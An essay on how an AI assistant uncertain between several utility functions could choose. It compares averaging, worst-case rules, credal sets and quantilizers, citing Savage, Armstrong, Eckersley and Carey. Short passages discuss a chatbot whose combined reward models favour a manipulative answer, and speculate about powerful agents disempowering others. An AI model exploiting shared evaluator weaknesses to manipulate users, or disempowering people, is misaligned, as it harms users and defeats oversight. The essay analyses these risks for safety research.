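An owner goes out and leaves her assistant to work on the house. The assistant has three candidate utility functions for her. In the first, she cares only about the garden. In the second, she wants the attic cleared to make a guest room, and in the third, because the old papers there are a fire risk. The designer has scaled all three from 0 to 1 and given them weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The designer didn't get these weights by counting owners, and they aren't the designer's precise beliefs, so neither of Demski's two conditions for maximising expected utility holds.

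| How the assistant spends the day | Garden (0.4) | Guest room (0.3) | Fire risk (0.3) | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the garden | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| All in the attic | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Half in each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An assistant that averages spends the whole day in the attic, while one that follows the worst-case rule, which picks the option whose lowest score is highest, splits the day. The designer therefore has to choose a rule as well as a prior. Some well-known arguments for averaging don't assume that anybody drew the owner's values from a population.

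### Bets and axioms

According to the Dutch book argument, degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability, because anyone whose beliefs don't will accept bets that together are certain to lose, like the pair that cost 1.05 units and returned 1. *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018) explains that the argument needs a premise connecting beliefs to prices, which the post calls Ramsey's Thesis.

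The weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 pass this test, but so do 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, under which the assistant would go to the garden. *There are no coherence theorems* adds that Dutch book arguments don't constrain preferences at all. The designer could have coherent weights and still use the worst-case rule.

A similar argument does apply to preferences. Someone who prefers strawberry ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to vanilla and vanilla to strawberry may pay for a series of swaps that ends where she began. But the worst-case rule avoids this just as averaging does, because both give each option a single number and so can't rank options in a circle. In *Complete Class* (2018), Demski objects to both kinds of argument because they constrain real decisions by what would happen in hypothetical games, and he says that belief isn't the same thing as willingness to bet.

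Leonard Savage's theorem assumes more and proves more. *On rereading Savage* (2021) compares it with two earlier results. Bruno de Finetti took the value of money as given and derived probabilities from betting. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took probabilities as given and derived utilities from preferences between gambles. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from axioms about preferences between acts.

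One of his axioms excludes the worst-case rule. Under this axiom, a comparison between two acts mustn't depend on the cases in which they have the same result. Suppose one plan scores (0.5, 0.5, *x*) under the three candidates and another scores (1, 0.2, *x*). Since the plans tie under the third candidate, the value of *x* shouldn't affect their ranking. If *x* is 0.5, the worst-case rule ranks the first plan higher, because its lowest score is 0.5 and the second plan's is 0.2. If *x* is 0, both plans have a lowest score of 0 and the rule ranks them equally. Averaging with the designer's weights ranks the second plan higher in both cases.

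Anyone who accepts all the axioms must therefore act as if she were averaging. But someone who would choose the attic and someone who would choose the garden can both satisfy them. The first might give the garden candidate a weight of 0.4, and the second 0.6. The theorem also derives the weights from a complete set of preferences, whereas a designer with an engineered prior has weights and no such preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) doubts that a person must be able to compare, for example, two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. It reports that most decision theorists require only that she could fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other axioms. She could often do so in many ways, which needn't all imply the same prior.

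Meacham and Weisberg go further in *Rejecting Representationalism*, where they argue that such theorems can't justify either having probabilistic beliefs or maximising expected utility.

### Options that are best under some prior

Demski prefers an argument that doesn't depend on bets. It uses the complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. An option is admissible if no alternative, including choosing at random, scores at least as well under every candidate and better under at least one. An agent seems to have no reason to choose an inadmissible option.

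Splitting the day is only just admissible, because tossing a coin between the garden and the attic gives the same expected score, 0.5, under every candidate. If splitting the day scored 0.45, perhaps because switching tasks takes time, the coin toss would be better under all three candidates. No set of weights would then make splitting the day the best choice, because at least one of the garden and the attic would always average 0.5 or more.

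By the theorem, with finitely many candidates and options, an option is admissible exactly when it has the highest average under some set of positive weights. One direction is easy to prove. If an option has the highest average under positive weights, no other option can do better under one candidate and at least as well under all the others, because that other option would then have a higher average.

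For the other direction, write each option as a list of scores $v=(v_1,\dots,v_n)$, one for each candidate, and let $S$ be the set of all lists the agent can achieve. $S$ is convex, meaning that it contains every point on a line between two of its members, because the agent can choose at random between them. If $v$ is admissible, $S$ contains none of the points that improve on $v$. Those points also form a convex set, so a flat surface separates the two sets. The direction perpendicular to it supplies weights $w_i$, none of them negative, such that

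$$\sum_i w_i v_i\;\ge\;\sum_i w_i s_i\quad\text{for every } s \text{ in } S .$$

(When the options are finite in number, it is possible to choose a surface that makes all the weights positive.)

Splitting the day is tied for best with the other two options when the garden candidate has weight 0.5 and the other two candidates share the remaining 0.5 in any proportion. If splitting the day scored 0.6, it would be the best option for any weight on the garden candidate between 0.4 and 0.6.

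The theorem gives the designer a good reason to avoid wasteful choices, but it can't help the designer choose between the assistant's three options because all of them are admissible. Demski says the theorem supports only the use of "some" prior, and that realistic agents have other reasons to prefer a widely spread one. He also warns that the justification weakens when the sets of possibilities are unbounded, as a list of utility functions might well be.

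The theorem also doesn't show that the weights are probabilities. Demski points out that the proof never assumes that the agent is uncertain which candidate is correct. If we replace the candidates with people, the same proof shows that any Pareto-optimal group decision maximises a weighted sum of the members' utilities, which is close to a well-known result of Harsanyi's. The weights then represent how much each person counts. With utility functions, the weights also depend on scale, because multiplying one candidate's scores by ten changes the weights but not which options are admissible. The weights are therefore closer to Fallenstein and Stiennon's loudness than to a prior.

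### Assuming the worst

The worst-case rule ignores the weights, so the assistant would spend half the day in the garden even if the garden candidate had a weight of one in a million.

Armstrong thinks this is a serious fault. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), he considers an agent that knows which variables might matter but not which of them do. Some might be valuable in proportion to their amount. Others might be necessary, so that everything else is worthless without them, as with the existence of conscious minds. Suppose $n$ of $N$ possible necessities really are necessary, and the agent can't tell which. An agent that averages treats losing one of them as losing a fraction $n/N$ of the total value. An agent that follows the worst-case rule treats it as losing everything, even if there are a trillion trillion possible necessities and only one is real.

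The worst-case rule gives worse results if something that might be necessary is already gone. Suppose there are a thousand equally likely candidates. The world scores 0 under one of them, because it lacks something that candidate treats as necessary, and 100 under the other 999. The agent can reduce every 100 to 1 in exchange for a one-in-a-million chance of restoring the missing thing, which would raise the 0 to 1. An agent following the rule accepts, because the lowest expected score rises from 0 to 0.000001, even though the average falls from 99.9 to about 1. As Armstrong says, there is no limit to how much such an agent would give up.

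He argues generally that anyone who recommends a worst-case rule needs a reason to expect it to work better. If the reason is that averaging would cause some problem, the designer can ask how bad the problem is and how much she would give up to avoid it, then build the answer into the candidates and their weights. He did this in his earlier model when he made each candidate take the lowest value in its set of variables. He says the argument is not fully proven, and concedes that a simple minimum might be safer in practice because people may make mistakes when they try to write down all their trade-offs.

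This practical exception covers many cases. A designer can have evidence that she tends to leave things out without knowing what she has left out or how much it matters. Armstrong himself says that getting numbers such as $n$ slightly wrong does little harm, but that omitting a variable or putting it in the wrong category can be disastrous.

There is always a prior that matches the worst-case rule, at least if the agent can choose at random. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that

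$$\max_d\min_i v_i(d)=\min_w\max_d\sum_i w_i v_i(d),$$

where $d$ ranges over the agent's policies and $w$ over sets of weights. The best guaranteed score equals the best average under the least favourable weights. For the house, these put 0.5 on the garden candidate. But they depend on what the agent can do. If a whole day in the attic were worth 3 under the last two candidates, and half a day 1.5, the least favourable weight on the garden candidate would be 0.75, although nobody had learned anything about the owner. A prior that changes with the available options is hard to regard as anyone's belief, or as the reason Armstrong was asking for.

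A commenter on his post objected that an adversary might choose the unknown values. In the commenter's example, a vehicle has to cross ground where an opponent has laid landmines. In a simpler version, the opponent can mine one of three roads, and the designer puts probability 0.2 on the first road being mined and 0.4 on each of the others. An agent that averages always takes the first road, so an opponent who works this out will mine it. An agent that picks a road at random hits the mine a third of the time, whichever road the opponent mines. The commenter noted that finding this strategy means looking for the worst possible placement of the mines, which is much like using a minimum.

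The least favourable prior doesn't quite solve this, since it gives each road a probability of 1/3. The agent then calculates that the roads are equally good, so it might still take the first one every day. An agent that averages prefers a random choice only if its model includes an opponent who responds to its policy. Armstrong could reply that the designer should include such an opponent in the model.

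Dangerous options can exist without anyone planting them. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a large and rich enough space of options is bound to contain some that implement adversarial strategies, and these may not appear until the optimiser is powerful. To include this danger in the prior, a designer would have to estimate its size before seeing any examples.

### A range instead of a number

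A designer who can't defend a weight of exactly 0.4 might be able to defend a range from 0.3 to 0.6. Theorists of imprecise probability represent this kind of uncertainty with a set of distributions, called a credal set. A common rule is to calculate each option's average utility under every distribution in the set and pick the option whose lowest average is highest.

With this range, a day in the garden averages between 0.3 and 0.6, and a day in the attic between 0.4 and 0.7. Splitting the day always averages 0.5, so the assistant splits it. If the range is 0.35 to 0.45, the attic averages at least 0.55, and the assistant goes there. A narrow enough range gives the same choice as a single prior, and a range from 0 to 1 gives the same choice as the worst-case rule.

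For this decision, the designer only has to say whether the garden candidate's weight could be above 0.5. That is easier than estimating the weight, but it is still a judgement about the owner.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, apply the idea to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. Their uncertainty is about the environment and not about which utility function to serve. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a while, so the probabilities it gives to its next observations can add up to less than 1. Other researchers have interpreted the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it as ignorance. If $\nu$ stands for the incomplete probabilities, the credal set $\mathrm{Core}(\nu)$ contains every complete distribution that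 gives each event at least as much probability as $\nu$ does. They then value a utility function $f$ by its Choquet integral, which equals the lowest expected utility in the set:

$$\oint f\,d\nu=\min_{p\,\in\,\mathrm{Core}(\nu)}\int f\,dp .$$

Suppose an outcome worth 10 has probability 0.5 and an outcome worth 0 has probability 0.4. The missing 0.1 could belong to either, so the expected utility is between 5 and 6, and the Choquet integral is 5.

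The rule isn't always cautious. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 per step, while a risky one gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction each time. The first step has weight 1/2, and each later step has half the weight of the one before. If the missing probability means death, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, always taking the risky action is worth 4/3, because rewards in this environment are never below 1 and the worst case is therefore a reward of 1 on every remaining step. How cautious a pessimistic rule makes an agent depends on which bad outcomes are included.

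Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't alone justify pessimism. An agent could instead use the highest average over the set, or one between the lowest and the highest, and the set doesn't determine which. So the designer has replaced a question about the prior with one about how to act on a set of priors.

### Being torn between orderings

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not use a single complete ranking of outcomes. He starts from paradoxes in population ethics, the study of how to compare groups of different people. The best known is Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox.

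World A contains only very happy people. World A+ contains the same people and many more whose lives are barely worth living, and it seems no worse than A. World Z has as many people as A+, all equally well off, at a level slightly above the average in A+, and it seems better than A+. But everyone in Z has a life only a little better than one not worth living, so Z seems worse than A. No complete ranking can satisfy all three judgements.

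Eckersley considers two ways to represent the conflict. One is to let an agent leave some pairs of worlds unranked. He proves that the agent must then leave at least two of the judgements in such a cycle undecided. If it accepted that A+ is no worse than A and that Z is better than A+, it would have to rank Z above A.

Alternatively, the agent could have a probability distribution over complete rankings. Every ranking contradicts at least one of the $n$ judgements in a cycle, so the probabilities that each judgement is wrong add up to at least 1, and at least one of these probabilities is $1/n$ or more. In Parfit's paradox, the agent has to give a probability of at least 1/3 to one of three judgements being wrong, although each seems compelling. This constraint applies to the prior regardless of where it came from.

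Suppose the agent gives a probability of 1/3 to each of the three rankings that break only one judgement. Each world is then best under one ranking. The agent can't average, because rankings don't measure how much better one world is than another. Choosing the world more likely to be better in each pair also fails, because it produces a cycle, as normalising each decision separately did. Eckersley suggests picking at random among the options that are sufficiently likely to be best, or taking the most likely one only if it leads by some margin and otherwise asking for supervision. Under the second rule, the agent would ask for supervision here, because all three worlds are equally likely to be best.

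He conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others, except those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. This seems doubtful for an agent that averages over utility functions, because if it can never resolve its uncertainty, it acts as if it were certain of the average. The conjecture is more plausible for an agent that asks for guidance when its possible objectives conflict, although such an agent may stop asking if it learns enough.

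### Combining several reward models

Developers face a practical version of this choice when they train a chatbot against several reward models. Suppose three models score a manipulative answer at 0.97 and a fourth scores it at 0.4, while all four score an honest answer at 0.8. The manipulative answer averages about 0.83, so averaging selects it, while the worst-case rule selects the honest one. Averaging the logarithms of the scores is a compromise between the two rules. It gives the manipulative answer an effective score of about 0.78, so the honest answer narrowly wins.

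Accuracy still collapsed under this compromise in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, where most of the evaluators shared a weakness. If the fourth reward model in the example also gave the manipulative answer 0.97, every rule would choose it, including the worst-case rule. A conservative rule relies on disagreement among the models, so it can't reject a bad answer that they all score highly.

In the lava experiments, by contrast, planning for the worst case among sampled weights helped because some samples gave lava a very low score. These results suggest that having a candidate that gives the bad option a low score matters more than choosing the perfect rule for combining candidates.

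### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a rule that gives some protection even when every candidate utility function misses the problem. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the rule, which needs a distribution $\gamma$ over actions that the designer trusts, such as the probability that a person would take each action. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, then draws one at random, in proportion to $\gamma$, from the top fraction $q$.

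Suppose people looking after the house split the day 90% of the time, spend it all in the garden 5% of the time and all in the attic 5% of the time. A quantilizer with $q$ = 0.1 that ranks options by the designer's average samples from the best tenth of this distribution. Spending the whole day in the attic makes up half of that tenth and splitting the day makes up the other half, so the assistant does each with probability 0.5.

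No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\gamma$. If $Q(a)$ is the probability that the quantilizer takes action $a$, and $c(a)$ is any cost that is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a\gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

Suppose one person in a thousand would do something in the attic that causes the owner 1,000 units of harm, for an average harm of 1. A quantilizer with $q$ = 0.1 does this at most one time in a hundred, so its average harm is at most 10, whereas a maximiser might do it every time.

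The proof makes no assumption about $c$, which could come from a utility function that isn't among the candidates, or from an adversary, as long as $\gamma$ stays the same. The guarantee therefore needs no prior over utility functions, although the agent may still use one to rank its actions.

Taylor also proved that no rule with this kind of guarantee gets more expected utility than quantilizing. Suppose a rule made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under $\gamma$. If that action had a cost and every other action had zero cost, the rule would break the limit. So a rule that respects the limit for all possible costs must give each action a probability of at most $\gamma(a)/q$. A quantilizer gets the most utility within these caps because it gives the highest-ranked actions their maximum probability first. A commenter under *Explained simply quantilizers* regards this theorem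 as more important than the general advice to stay close to a safe policy, which developers already follow when they train chatbots. The commenter adds that drawing $N$ actions from $\gamma$ and taking the best is simpler and almost as good. This method makes no action more than $N$ times as likely as it is under $\gamma$.

The designer still has to choose $q$. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, supposes that an action's true value is its stated utility minus a hidden loss, and that the hidden loss averages at most $k$ under $\gamma$. If stated utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 under $\gamma$, a quantilizer is sure of an average true value of at least

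$$1-\frac q2-\frac kq .$$

This is highest when $q=\sqrt{2k}$. If $k$ is 0.02, the best $q$ is 0.2, which guarantees 0.8, while imitating people guarantees 0.48. But if the designer believes $k$ is 0.02 and it is really 0.08, her quantilizer guarantees only 0.5, while a $q$ of 0.4 would have guaranteed 0.6. *Embedded Agency* asks how anyone is supposed to estimate such an error or decide how much risk to accept.

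Even so, the designer may be better placed to answer this question than to justify a prior over values. She can observe what people do in attics, so $\gamma$ can be a real distribution with measurable frequencies. She also has some idea of how badly their ordinary behaviour turns out, because people have experienced the results. The *AISC team report* turned to quantilizers and similar methods because of doubts that an agent could have the ideal distribution, though testing of these methods was unfinished.

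The assumption about hidden effects matters because the guarantee covers costs but not hidden benefits that the agent might lose by departing from $\gamma$. Suppose 1% of ordinary actions have an unseen benefit of 1,000 and another 1% have an unseen cost of 1,000, so that the two cancel out. A quantilizer with $q$ = 0.1 might keep all the costly actions and none of the beneficial ones, and so lose 100 on average. According to Carey, if hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only imitation offers any guarantee. If the hidden loss from any action has a known upper limit but hidden gains have none, either maximising or imitating gives the best guarantee, depending on that limit and on $k$.

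Carey thinks unlimited gains and losses are the right model for an AI with a fully general task, since its actions could have large effects far into the future. For narrower tasks, quantilizing would require that doing slightly better than people is enough, and that people have expressed everything important in either the stated utility function or their own behaviour. He thinks it is still unclear whether any important task meets these conditions.

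The limit also grows when the agent makes many choices. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes each of ten decisions separately with $q$ = 0.1, it can make a particular sequence of ten actions $10^{10}$ times as likely as it was under $\gamma$. A disaster that requires all ten steps could go from almost impossible to certain. Quantilizing whole plans instead keeps the factor at 10, but the agent needs a trusted distribution over plans, and people will have left far fewer examples of whole plans than of single actions.
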